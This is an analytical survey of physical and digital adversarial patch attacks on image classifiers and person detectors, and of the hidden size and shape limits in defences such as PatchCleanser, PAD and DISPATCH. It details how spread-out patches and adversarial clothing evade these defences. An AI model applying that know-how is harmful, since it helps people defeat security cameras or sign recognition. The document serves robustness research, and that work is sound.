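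Output ranges work poorly on networks without such training. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, calculated them for a small CIFAR-10 network and the first 100 test images. An exact method had shown that no change to a single pixel could alter the network's answer for 61 of these images, but the output ranges could not prove this for any of them.

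Exact methods avoid this problem but take much longer. A 784-pixel image has about 15.6 billion choices of four pixels, too many to check one by one. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen set out to speed up a verifier called CoVerD, which picks larger groups of pixels so that every choice of four lies inside at least one group, much as a covering mask set hides every patch. If CoVerD proves that no change to the pixels in a group can change the model's answer, that proof covers every choice within the group. Otherwise, it splits the group and tries again.

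Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen improved the proof for each group of pixels by using the fact that the attacker can change only a few of them. This made CoVerD between 1.2 and 7.1 times faster on its hardest tests. They still allowed up to five hours per image on eight graphics cards, even for small networks and images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Exact checking is therefore far from able to handle the thousand or so pixels in a typical ImageNet patch.

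### Placing several patches together

Attackers can also choose the positions of several patches jointly. The attack in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* uses transparent ink that absorbs infrared light. People do not notice the ink on a face, but a near-infrared camera records it as dark spots.

Each candidate layout specifies the centre of every patch and the distances from that centre to points on the patch's outline. The search starts with random layouts, combines and alters them, and replaces a layout when a new one works better. It needs only the scores that the recognition system returns. Patches may cover areas such as the cheeks and forehead, but not the eyes or mouth. The search also accounts for how skin reflects infrared light, so that the printed shapes still work on a real face.

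In physical tests, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 64% for an earlier attack that used printed glasses. The two attacks differ in the material, shape, position and number of patches, so the comparison does not show how much using several patches helped. But patches on the forehead and both cheeks violate the assumption that an attacker uses one small square patch.

Even a masking defence designed for a single patch can withstand some attacks that use several patches together. Suppose two stickers fool a classifier only when both are visible. A mask that hides either sticker restores the correct label, and the label stays correct when PatchCleanser adds more masks. PatchCleanser then returns the correct label, although its certificate does not cover the attack.

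Two stickers that can each mislead the classifier alone are more dangerous. If they are too far apart for one mask to hide both, every first-round image shows at least part of one sticker. As with an oversized patch, the attacker wins if all 36 images produce the same wrong label. A defence prepared for K patches has the same weakness against K + 1 stickers that each work alone.

Fooling a masking defence with several stickers is harder than fooling an undefended model, because each sticker must work while masks cover other parts of the picture. Small stickers may still be enough, given how often Chen and colleagues fooled an undefended classifier with a single 1% patch. The search for infrared patches scores each layout with all its patches visible, so it does not favour layouts that still work when some patches are hidden. An attacker could change this by also scoring each layout with some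 of the patches hidden.

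## Patches spread across a whole object

A defence designed for two or three patches gives no guarantee against dozens of small ones spread across an object. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack of this kind, aimed mainly at PatchCleanser. The attack changes 3%, 6% or 12% of an image's pixels in many separate places. Even at 3%, PatchCleanser correctly classified only about one in ten attacked ImageNet photographs.

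Distributed patches are older than certified defences. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) introduced RP2, an attack that put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. PatchCleanser appeared four years later, so those tests do not show whether masking would have helped.

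### How a spread patch survives masking

According to He et al., PatchCleanser relies on two assumptions about its masks. They must be small enough that the classifier still recognises an object wherever one is placed on it, and large enough that at least one covers the whole patch. Both can hold for a compact patch, but a patch that spans the whole image would need a mask the size of the image, which would hide the object.

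When PatchCleanser is configured for a patch covering 3% of the image, each of its 36 masks is 69 pixels wide and covers 9.5% of the image. If the patch is split into pieces spread evenly across the image, one mask hides about a tenth of them and two hide at most a fifth. Configuring the defence for a 12% patch widens the masks to 102 pixels, but two of them still leave nearly 60% of the pieces visible.

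Spreading the pieces may not be enough, because the attack usually depends on their combined effect and covering a few can restore the correct label. DorPatch therefore optimises the pattern while parts of the image are covered, so that the wrong label does not depend on any one group of pieces. Brown and colleagues similarly averaged over backgrounds and viewing angles to make their patch work in any scene. DorPatch also targets a single wrong label, even if the attacker does not care which, because different wrong labels under different masks would trigger PatchCleanser's second round.

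If all 36 masked images give the same wrong label, PatchCleanser returns that label under case I. If every pair of masks also gives that label, the attacked image passes the consistency check used for certification. He et al. count such an image as certified, although the formal procedure also requires the label to be correct.

### Results on ImageNet

The test used 1,000 randomly chosen photographs that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly, so the classifier's accuracy without an attack was 100%. The results are therefore not directly comparable with certified accuracies, which cover all test images. The classifier was the ResNet released by the PatchCleanser team, already trained on partly hidden images.

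He and colleagues set up the defence for patches of 3%, 6% and 12%. They call these percentages mask sizes, but the percentages refer to the largest square patch the defence expects, and the masks are larger. The table shows robust accuracy for DorPatch, RP2 and the single patches of LaVAN, the attack by Karmon and colleagues. The last column gives the share of attacked images that were both misclassified and certified.

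| Attack | Pixels changed | No defence | Defence set for 3% | Defence set for 12% | Wrong and certified (3% setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DorPatch | 3% | 4.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 49.8% |
| DorPatch | 6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| DorPatch | 12% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 87.1% |
| RP2 | 3% | 0.0% | 56.4% | 63.0% | 0.8% |
| RP2 | 6% | 0.0% | 25.8% | 43.2% | 2.7% |
| RP2 | 12% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 22.2% | 5.5% |
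| LaVAN | 3% | 6.2% | 89.1% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| LaVAN | 6% | 1.2% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| LaVAN | 12% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 81.6% | 0.0% |

Against the 3% version of DorPatch, PatchCleanser raised robust accuracy only from 4.4% to 10.2%. It misclassified and certified half of the attacked images, and misclassified another 40% without certifying them. Larger masks hardly changed robust accuracy, but they reduced the share of attacked images that were misclassified and certified from 49.8% to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 13.2% with a 3% budget and zero with the larger budgets.

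DorPatch achieved this with faint changes. PatchCleanser's threat model restricts where the attacker's pixels can lie but lets them take any value. DorPatch breaks the restriction on location, but it limits how far pixels can change from their original values, which makes the digital version nearly invisible.

Allowing more visible changes made the attack stronger. In a separate test with a 3% budget, He and colleagues assigned each image a random target label and permitted almost four times as much distortion on average. The classifier gave the target label for 91.0% of the images, with or without PatchCleanser, and robust accuracy under the defence was about 1%.

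### Whether spreading alone is enough

He and colleagues say in their introduction that RP2 "cannot evade PatchCleanser", because the masks damage its stickers. Their own table contradicts this. With a 12% budget, RP2 reduced PatchCleanser's robust accuracy to 16.7%. The statement is more defensible for the 3% budget, where PatchCleanser still classified more than half of the images correctly. It is also fair if evading PatchCleanser means getting a wrong answer certified, since this happened for at most 5.5% of the RP2 images. Later, they acknowledge that PatchCleanser's accuracy against RP2 stays "reasonably low" and that distributing a patch helps the attacker.

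The RP2 result came from an attack that was not designed to counter masks. An attacker who spreads strong stickers widely enough can apparently beat PatchCleanser most of the time without tailoring the attack to it.

To find out which parts of DorPatch mattered, He and colleagues removed them one at a time, using the 3% budget and the defence set for 3%.

| Version of DorPatch | Robust accuracy | Wrong and certified |
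|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| Without the rule that spreads pieces evenly | 9.0% | 47.5% |
| Without practice on partly covered images | 86.7% | 0.0% |

Training the patch on partly covered images accounts for almost all of the effect. The rule for spreading the pieces made little difference here, perhaps because a patch that has to work with masks in many positions must spread out anyway. The rule mattered more for certificates when the masks were larger. With the defence set for 12%, removing the rule lowered the share of images that were both misclassified and certified from 38.1% to 26.9%.

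The last row seems to support the claim that spreading alone is not enough, but RP2 did much better without any such practice, leaving 56.4% at the same budget. One likely reason is that RP2 puts no limit on how much each pixel changes, so its stickers may still work after a mask removes some of them. DorPatch's fainter changes may fail after a similar loss unless the attack prepares for it. He and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the two attacks at equal strength.

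### Single patches wider than any mask

The same experiments help to show what happens when a single patch is too large for PatchCleanser's masks, a case its proof does not cover. A square patch covering 12% of the image is about 78 pixels wide, but the masks for a 3% patch are only 69 pixels wide. Even the best-placed mask leaves about 1,300 of the larger patch's pixels visible, more than the area of a 2% patch.

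PatchCleanser nevertheless classified 76.2% of these images correctly against LaVAN and 77.4% against LOAP, an attack that also searches for the best position. Preparing the defence for the correct patch size raised these figures only to 81.6% and 78.9%. The certificate no longer holds at all when the patch is larger than the masks, but measured accuracy against these two attacks fell by only a few points.

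If a mask covers most of the patch, only a border stays visible, and the attacker never optimised that border to work alone. The classifier then usually recovers the correct label, and PatchCleanser's second round can confirm it. This protection depends on the attacker not knowing the masks. DorPatch shows how much a spread patch can gain from being optimised on partly covered images, and an oversized single patch might gain too. He et al. did not test this, so the 76% result applies only to attackers who have not optimised for the masks.

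That result is for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, PatchCleanser set for 3% patches had a robust accuracy of 41.8% against LaVAN's 12% patches and 37.5% against LOAP's. Even patches within the 3% limit reduced its accuracy to about 60%, so it started with a smaller margin than on ImageNet.

### Why the theorem still holds

These results are consistent with PatchCleanser's theorem, whose proof requires a mask that hides every pixel the attacker changed. No mask does this for DorPatch, so the theorem does not apply.

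A counterexample would be a patch that fits inside one of the masks and still changes the answer for an image that has passed the two-mask check with its true label. He and colleagues do not claim to have found one, and they state that they removed the assumption of a compact patch. The LaVAN patches that succeeded within the 3% limit are not counterexamples either, because many ImageNet photographs fail the two-mask check and therefore have no certificate.

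He and colleagues argue that attacks like theirs can in practice evade every certified defence that relies on a compact patch, but PatchCleanser is the only certified defence they tested. With strip voting, a patch whose pieces touch most of the columns certainly rules out a certificate, because it can affect too many votes. It is harder to predict whether the patch would also change the winning label. Each strip contains only a few of the pieces, and a pattern that still works when a mask covers a tenth of the picture might fail when only a narrow column is visible.

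### Other defences against DorPatch

The full two-patch version of PatchCleanser needs so many classifier runs that He and colleagues tested only its first round, with two masks at a time. With the defence set for 3%, robust accuracy rose from 10.2% to 16.3% against the smallest budget and from 1.2% to 3.1% against the 6% budget.

A third row of that table, labelled 9%, lists a robust accuracy of 2.4% and an improvement of 1.4 points. The label is probably a mistake, because the single-mask tests did not include a 9% budget and subtracting the improvement gives 1.0%, the accuracy measured for 12%. A second round of masking might protect some more images, but two masks are poorly suited to a patch with pieces all over the picture.

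Another approach is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. He et al. tested two such CIFAR-10 models from earlier research against DorPatch. One had been trained on images with faint noise all over, and the other on images with compact rectangles covering about 12% of the area. The table gives their robust accuracy.

| Attacks used in training | 1.5% budget | 3% budget | 6% budget | 12% budget |
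|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise everywhere | 70.7% | 57.3% | 31.4% | 13.0% |
| Compact 12% rectangles | 64.7% | 29.6% | 7.0% | 0.9% |

Normally trained versions of both networks scored no more than 12% at any budget, so both kinds of training helped against small budgets. The second model trained on patches with the same area as the largest version of DorPatch and still failed almost completely, so training on compact patches seems to carry over poorly to scattered ones. The noise-trained model did better, possibly because DorPatch's faint changes resemble noise, though the networks' different designs may also explain the gap. He and colleagues expect that training on DorPatch itself would work better but would take a lot of computation.

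They also tried the two early defences that Chiang and colleagues had broken, gradient smoothing and digital watermarking. Against a 3% DorPatch, robust accuracy was 35.9% with smoothing and 19.6% with watermarking. Smoothing probably did better because DorPatch places its changes in detailed parts of the picture, which smoothing dims. DorPatch also favours continuous, natural-looking structures, and when He and colleagues removed this preference, robust accuracy with smoothing rose to 75.5%.

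Smoothing and watermarking both appeared to be more than 98% accurate against the single patches of LaVAN and LOAP. These figures are hard to accept because a patch should not make a defended classifier more accurate, and on unattacked images smoothing was only 96.0% accurate and watermarking 90.9%. The attacks were also not adapted to the defences, unlike those of Chiang and colleagues.

### The printed test and the attacker's costs

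For a physical test, He and colleagues printed two ImageNet pictures of street signs and fixed them to a wall. PatchCleanser had classified and certified both pictures before the attack. They then attached printed pieces covering 12% of each picture and filmed the pictures with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, at angles of up to 30 degrees and under different lighting. They compared DorPatch with a single square patch designed to blend into the sign, and measured accuracy on 1,000 video frames for each condition.

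| Attack | No defence | Defence set for 3% | Defence set for 6% | Defence set for 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DorPatch | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Blended single patch | 16.0% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 66.4% |

The pieces still worked after being printed and filmed. But the 1,000 frames show only two flat pictures, and neighbouring video frames are very similar, so the test is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other objects. RP2's test used a real stop sign seen from a moving vehicle, which is closer to actual driving, but it did not include a masking defence.

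The 66.4% for the single patch is surprising, because the patch was within the 12% limit and both original pictures had certificates. This is probably because a certificate applies only to one exact digital image. Every photograph of the printed sign is a new image with its own lighting, angle and blur, and may fail the two-mask check even if the original passed.

Preparing DorPatch took about 30 minutes, compared with 5 for the single patch. Most of the 30 minutes went on cutting out the pieces, and attaching them took a minute or two. The extra work might discourage a casual prankster, but it is minor for anyone who has already optimised a patch against a particular model.

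The need for access to the model is a more serious obstacle. In the main tests, the attacker had all of the classifier's parameters but did not know how PatchCleanser was set up. This makes the attack practical against publicly available models. The attack still takes the defence into account, since it was trained on covered images, which prepares it for masking in general.

When He and colleagues made 6% patches for a DenseNet-121 and tried them on a ResNet-50, only 45.3% of the attacks succeeded. They therefore recommend keeping the model secret until better defences exist. Judging by this one pair of models, secrecy would stop roughly half of such attacks. Attackers could try to raise their success rate by optimising against several models at once. For signs with words, He and colleagues also suggest checking the classifier's answer with software that reads the text, but they did not test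 this.

### Replies in 2025 and 2026

*SuperPure* (Khalili, Park and colleagues, 2025) responded to DorPatch with a defence that makes no assumption about the number of patches. It shrinks the image, enlarges it again with a neural network trained to restore natural detail, and compares the result with the original. The network reconstructs ordinary scenery well and adversarial patches badly, so SuperPure blanks out the pixels that differ most and repeats the process until it finds few new ones. An extended version, SuperPure+, then enlarges the whole image with the network and shrinks it back, which smooths away fainter changes.

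Khalili and colleagues tested the defences on DorPatch images with a 12% budget. PAD is an earlier defence that looks for patches without being given their size or number.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against DorPatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 69% | 0% |
| PAD | 48% | 39% |
| SuperPure | 71% | 0% |
| SuperPure+ | 80% | 59% |

A second team confirmed that DorPatch defeats PatchCleanser. The table also shows that SuperPure's search for suspicious pixels does not help, because DorPatch's changes are too faint to cross its threshold. SuperPure's whole gain comes from its final step of enlarging and shrinking the image, which also raises accuracy on clean images by sharpening them.

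The 59% was measured against an attack that did not account for SuperPure. Khalili and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker could calculate gradients through the entire defence. Robust accuracy was then 60.4% against a single 48-pixel patch and 51.5% against a 64-pixel one. In another adaptive test, they placed up to eight 32-pixel patches around the image and accuracy stayed high, but each pixel could change by only about 3% of its full range, a restriction that does not apply to a sticker. The most informative test, a spread patch that the attacker optimises against SuperPure+ itself, is missing.

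That test may well give a lower figure. Khalili and colleagues attribute the defence's strength partly to processing steps that make gradients unreliable. The digital watermarking defence also contains steps that gradients cannot pass through, and Chiang and colleagues broke it by substituting an approximation for those steps.

Khalili and colleagues' comparison on single patches probably overstates SuperPure's advantage over a well-trained PatchCleanser, although this does not affect the DorPatch result. They report that PatchCleanser with a vision transformer correctly classified 44.2% of images with a 32-pixel patch, well below the 62.1% that Xiang and colleagues certified for the same patch size. Measured accuracy cannot fall below certified accuracy on the same model and images, so the two teams must have used different classifiers or settings. Their clean accuracies also differ, at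 72.1% for Khalili and colleagues and 83.9% for Xiang and colleagues.

*IAP* (2025) describes a patch whose position and pixel changes are chosen to make it hard to see, and reports that the patch defeats several defences. Its low visibility threatens defences that search for conspicuous regions, whereas DorPatch evades masking mainly because it is spread out.

Certified defences do not yet cover the spread patches used in attacks. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues still guaranteed the correct label only for "any patch that fits inside one mask". Certificates based on the number of changed pixels, regardless of position, cover spread patches in principle. But those of Levine and Feizi typically reached only 16 pixels on ImageNet, whereas the smallest version of DorPatch changes about 1,500.

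## Size and shape limits hidden in defences without proofs

Unlike certified defences, many empirical defences state no limits on patch size or shape. But their designers still have to choose which patches to train on, what shapes to look for and how large an area to examine at a time, and these choices make the defences work better against some patches than others.

Most of these defences protect object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise. The usual score is average precision. In the tests below, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

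### Training on particular patches

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) trained the detector YOLOv2 to recognise patches as a class of object, so that it would report both a person and the patch on their chest. Against patches optimised for each model, the new detector had an average precision of 80.3% for people, compared with 33.9% for the original.

Ji and colleagues trained the detector on 160 patches and kept another 40 for testing. All 200 were snapshots from only 20 optimisation runs of a single attack method, which makes rectangular patches. On pictures of new people, average precision was 78.7% with the training patches and 77.8% with the test patches. The small gap shows that the detector works on patches very similar to those it was trained on, but it is no evidence about other sizes or shapes.

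Adversarial training also depends on assumptions about patch size and shape. A 2019 method by Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik trains a classifier on images that an attack has partly covered with a rectangle. Ji and colleagues describe it as highly robust to several physical attacks but too computationally demanding for detectors. Whoever runs the training has to choose the rectangle's dimensions, and the DorPatch tests showed that training on large rectangles does not make a model robust to every smaller attack.

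### Filling in a square

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a segmenter, a network that marks which pixels belong to a patch. They trained it first on 55,000 images with 100 × 100-pixel squares pasted in, then on squares designed to fool it. The defence blanks out the marked pixels and passes the image to an ordinary detector.

An attacker may still get the segmenter to miss part of the patch, so a second step fills in the gaps by assuming that the patch is a square. For every possible s × s square, it counts the pixels where the segmenter's mask differs from that square. If the count is at most γs², where γ is a tolerance, the defence blanks out the whole square. This always removes the entire s × s patch if the segmenter is wrong at no more than γs² pixels, but the segmenter isn't guaranteed to be that accurate.

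The defender has to list the possible values of s. Liu and colleagues used 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels for the COCO dataset. The method starts with a low tolerance and raises it until a square matches. If none matches at the highest tolerance, the method reports no patch.

The tolerance must stay below 1, because otherwise an empty mask would match every square and the defence would blank out the entire picture. This limits the patch size. Suppose the segmenter perfectly marks a square patch with side L. A 125-pixel square inside it differs from the mask at L² − 125² pixels, so it matches only if

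L ≤ 125 √(1 + γ),

which is less than 177 pixels. With a larger patch, the second step finds nothing, even though the segmenter has found everything. By the same formula, two separate patches of equal size also match nothing, because every pixel of one counts as an error when the method tests a square over the other.

For patches of unknown shape, Liu and colleagues add the segmenter's original mask to the completed one. The defence can still remove patches that do not match any square, but it loses the guarantee.

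Against a 100-pixel patch and an attacker who adapted to the defence, the defended detector's average precision on COCO was 44.0%, compared with 14.4% for the undefended detector and 49.0% without an attack. Training the segmenter against its own attacks accounted for most of the gain, and filling in the square added only 3.5 points. Liu and colleagues also found that the defence was strongly robust to circles, triangles and other simple shapes with the same number of pixels as the squares. But they placed only one patch in each image, and the largest patch in the main tests was 125 pixels wide, the largest size on their list.

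### Windows and leftover traces

Other defences look for statistical signs of a patch. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, use entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in an area are:

H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. In windows of 50 × 50 pixels, adversarial patches had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than natural images. Jedi slides a window over the picture, marks the places with unusually high entropy and discards scattered marks. A small network then expands the remaining marks into the full outline of a patch, and the defence paints over that area using the surrounding colours. Tarchoun and colleagues report that this corrects up to 94% of successful attacks.

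Several of these steps depend on the patch's size or shape. A 32-pixel square fills only 41% of a 50-pixel window, so its surroundings dilute the signal. Tarchoun and colleagues chose the final window size by searching for the best performance, so it depends on the patches used in that search. Discarding scattered marks helps to ignore ordinary edges but could also remove the pieces of a distributed patch. Tarchoun and colleagues trained the network that completes the outline on masks with the positions, sizes and shapes they considered likely.

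Tarchoun and colleagues argue that adversarial patches have high entropy because the attacker has to pack a lot of information into a restricted area, which assumes that the patch is small. When they limited a patch's entropy, it escaped detection but became much less effective. A larger patch might make up for that loss, so a test at one size doesn't rule out the attack at another.

The defence in *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) relies on the traces that a hidden object leaves in the detector's output. It inserts a small picture, such as a zebra, near a suspected hidden person and raises an alarm if the detector fails to find the zebra. It chooses where to put the picture by looking for boxes that the detector rejected but that still scored above a low threshold, 0.05 for the YOLO detectors. Feng and colleagues argue that a localised patch cannot completely erase the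 object from the output. But if a larger patch pushed every score for the person below 0.05, the defence would have nowhere to put the zebra and would treat the image as harmless.

### A larger patch against Feature Norm Clipping

Feature Norm Clipping, a 2021 defence by Yu and colleagues, caps the length of feature vectors everywhere in the image. A feature vector is a list of numbers that describes one part of the image inside a convolutional network, and it is usually longer where there is an adversarial patch. The defence has no window or list of sizes.

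Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, chose this defence to find out whether patch size matters even when a method does not depend on it explicitly. They placed square patches on people in photographs, with the side of each patch set to

l = c × d

where d is the diagonal of the box around the person. The usual value of c is 0.2. If the box is three times as tall as it is wide, the patch then covers about 13% of it. Zhang and colleagues increased c in steps to 0.3, at which the patch covers about 30% of the same box and is almost as wide. Every patch had 300 × 300 adjustable pixels before scaling, so a larger patch did not give the attacker more values to optimise.

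Against patches of the usual size, the undefended detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 37.3%. With Feature Norm Clipping, its average precision was above 53%, even against adaptive patches, which are optimised against the defended detector. As the patches grew, the defended detector's average precision stayed above 60% against non-adaptive patches but fell quickly against adaptive ones. When the patch's side was 1.5 times the usual length, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one. Tests with only standard-sized patches or only non-adaptive patches would have missed this failure.

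A likely reason is that the cap limits how much each part of the image can contribute, while a larger patch controls more parts.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues thought an oversized board was unnatural to carry, so they used clothes instead. They put a pattern on the shirt and trousers of a 3D model of a person, rendered the model from many angles against photographs of real places, and adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's confidence. Small random shifts during this process helped the pattern tolerate differences in fit. They then printed the pattern on fabric and had the fabric made into a shirt and trousers.

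They made four sets of clothes to attack Faster R-CNN. One targeted the undefended detector, one a version with adversarial training, one a version with Feature Norm Clipping, and the fourth all three at once.

Two actors, aged 22 to 28 and between 178 and 188 cm tall, wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded on a video frame if the detector drew no sufficiently accurate box around the person with a confidence above 0.5. The table shows the average success rates for two of the four sets.

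| Defence | Approach | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for three models at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | learns from images with faint noise | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Information Distribution Based Defense | filters areas by entropy and sharp changes | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Universal Defensive Frame | adds a trained frame to the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
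| Local Gradients Smoothing | dims areas with sharp changes | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | paints over areas with high entropy | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| Adversarial Patch-feature Energy | limits unusual features in suspicious areas | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| Segment and Complete | removes patches that a segmenter finds | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | finds patches with a trained detector | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Feature Norm Clipping | caps the length of feature vectors | 95.3% | 98.4% |

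The paper's abstract gives 96.06% for the undefended detector and "over 64.84%" for the nine defended ones. The results table gives 96.09% for the undefended detector, and 64.84% is the lowest of the nine defended rates. All the table's rates are multiples of 1/128, so the test probably used 128 frames for each set of clothes, or 64 per actor. This small sample of similar frames from two tall young adults is enough to show that the attack works, but not to rank defences that are a few points apart.

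Only the adversarially trained detector and Feature Norm Clipping were tested against adaptive attacks. The other seven defences were tested against clothes that were not designed to defeat them, so the reported attack success rates probably understate what a tailored attack could achieve.

Segment and Complete and NAPGuard both use networks that learned from examples to find patches. For all four sets of clothes, the success rate was the same with either defence as with none. In the simulated tests, Segment and Complete also reacted to harmless clothing. When the clothing had a random pattern, the detector's average precision was 88.5% without the defence and 48.5% with it.

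The strongest of the nine defences was trained on images containing faint noise, not patches. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 4/255 of the full range. Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector rarely fooled this model, but those designed against it succeeded in 76.6% of frames. The same clothes succeeded in only 46.9% of frames against Feature Norm Clipping, so Zhang and colleagues had to optimise against several models together.

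Jedi did best in the simulation against the fourth pattern, with an average precision of 17.2%, but the printed version hid the actors from it in 87.5% of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rendering, which was less realistic than real fabric. The simulated scores also suggest that the 0.5 confidence threshold does not explain the attack's success, because average precision also counts less confident boxes.

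The defences did best when the actors stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern was visible. When the actors faced the camera, the fourth set succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence.

### Whether clothing is a fair test

Besides being larger than a standard patch, the clothes follow the body, remain visible from every side and come from a different optimisation method. Zhang and colleagues did not make a small patch in the same way for comparison, so the results do not show how much of the success came from the larger area. Only their experiment with Feature Norm Clipping isolates the effect of size.

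Clothing is also especially hard for defences that find and remove patches. Even if such a defence located the shirt and trousers perfectly, removing them would leave little more than a head, hands and shoes. A person-shaped gap might still be recognisable, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Detecting people in adversarial clothes can still be possible. Ordinary clothes cover just as much of the body, and the undefended detector found most of the simulated people in random patterns. The adversarial clothes hid the actors from the detector but left their outline and posture visible.

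If a defence is claimed to work only against small patches, these results do not refute that claim, just as DorPatch does not refute PatchCleanser's theorem. But anyone who relies on a security camera needs to know about them, because an attacker can wear a shirt more easily than carry a board. The criticism is fairest for defences that state no size limit. Feature Norm Clipping had already failed against a square no wider than the person.

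### PAD's claim to need no limit

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the defence in *PAD* as independent of a patch's size, shape, number and position. It is based on two ideas. The first is that a patch has little to do with the scene around it, so PAD calculates the mutual information between neighbouring windows, which measures how much the contents of one reveal about the other. The second is that a patch's image quality often differs from the rest of the image because the patch comes from another source, so PAD compresses the image again at several quality settings and records how much each area changes.

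PAD adds the two maps and keeps the areas with the highest values. A general-purpose segmentation model then outlines every region in the picture, and PAD blackens the regions that lie mostly within those areas. PAD needs no training on patches.

The first idea does not quite match the method. Mutual information should be low where a patch is unrelated to its surroundings, but the published formulas give high values more weight. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) does report unusually high values over patches. This would make sense if the windows were small enough that a window and its neighbours fit inside the same patch, but the signal would then depend on the patch being larger than the windows.

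PAD cannot remove a region that fills more than about 40% of the picture, although Jing and colleagues say that it sets "no limitations on the quantity or proportion of patches". Its threshold keeps only the top fifth of the values in any image, and PAD removes a region only if at least half of it lies within that fifth. PAD also erases small isolated spots from the map so that clean images keep their ordinary detail, and this could erase scattered pieces of a patch from the map too.

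The tests covered 11 patches from three attack methods. Two were squares of 75 and 100 pixels in the corner of the image, and the other nine were scaled to the people in it. With the three printable patches, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 50% to 67% without PAD and 85% to 89% with it. Jing and colleagues also tested PAD on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in various shapes. PAD reduced the attacks' success rate to 2.27%, almost as low as the 2.17% for Segment and Complete, which had been trained on other photographs from the same collection.

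These results are good evidence that PAD works on different kinds of patch without retraining. They do not show that it works regardless of patch size, because the main tests did not enlarge the same patch step by step. The attackers in those tests also did not adapt to PAD.

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) varied patch size in *DISPATCH*, using the detector YOLOv3 and values of c up to 0.3. PAD did better than NutNet, a 2024 defence, when c was 0.2, but became less effective as the patches grew. At 0.3, NutNet kept average precision above 60%, while the undefended detector fell below 10%. PAD is therefore sensitive to size even when the attacker does not adapt. Zhang and colleagues did not include PAD among their nine defences and describe it as very slow, and Ma and colleagues measured more than a minute per image.

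### Newer defences and what they assume

A defence that doesn't need to know the patch's size can still assume there is only one patch. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence from 2023 against attacks that hide objects, divides the image along horizontal and vertical lines and combines the detections from the parts. It needs at least one part that contains none of the patch. Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in the image, which often breaks this condition. For Faster R-CNN attacked with a standard printable patch, average precision was 18.4% with ObjectSeeker and 51.0% without it.

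Ma and colleagues' defence, DISPATCH, repaints the whole image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It divides the picture into a chessboard of small squares and repaints the black squares using the white ones as context, then does the reverse. It compares the result with the original, sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed, and keeps the repainted version only for the pixels that changed a lot. The generator learned from ordinary photographs, so it tends to turn adversarial patterns into harmless ones.

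Average precision across three attacks and three detectors was 89.3% with DISPATCH, 87.2% with PAD and 68.6% with no defence. DISPATCH also did better than NutNet at every patch size tested. Its claim is therefore the best supported of the newer ones, but the defence still assumes that the patch does not cover the entire object. Inside a large patch, the squares used as context are also adversarial, so the repainted area may stay closer to the original.

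One of the three attacks uses a clothing pattern, but Ma and colleagues applied it as a patch with c = 0.25. That patch covers about 21% of a box three times as tall as it is wide, much less than a shirt and trousers would.

Ma and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that rewarded the patch for looking the same after repainting. Average precision with DISPATCH stayed above 90% for the standard printable patch. But the adapted patches were weak, since even the undefended detector scored between 76% and 86% against them, compared with 50% against the original patch. These tests all used a fixed patch size. Feature Norm Clipping failed when the attacker both adapted and enlarged the patch, a combination they did not try on DISPATCH.

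Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *Saliuitl*, state that their defence does not assume that the size, shape or number of patches is known or bounded. The defence measures how strongly an early layer of the network responds to each part of the image. It marks suspicious responses using a series of thresholds rather than one, and tracks how the marked area changes. A small trained network uses these changes to detect an attack. If it detects one, the defence paints over the areas with the strongest responses first and gradually extends to weaker ones.

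The process stops once the marked areas would cover half of the image, which is a generous size limit. For classifiers, it also stops as soon as the label changes, so an attacker might try to make a second wrong label appear when the defence has painted over only part of the patch. Victorica and colleagues tested single, double and triangular patches, and for classifiers also groups of four. This range is wider than in most earlier tests, but it doesn't include dozens of pieces or a complete outfit.

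PatchBlock, a 2026 defence from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, is meant for small devices such as cameras with built-in processors. They call it patch-agnostic, but they say that patches "occupy a small region of the image" and differ statistically from the rest. PatchBlock divides the image into overlapping 50 × 50-pixel windows, picks out the most unusual 1% and simplifies their contents.

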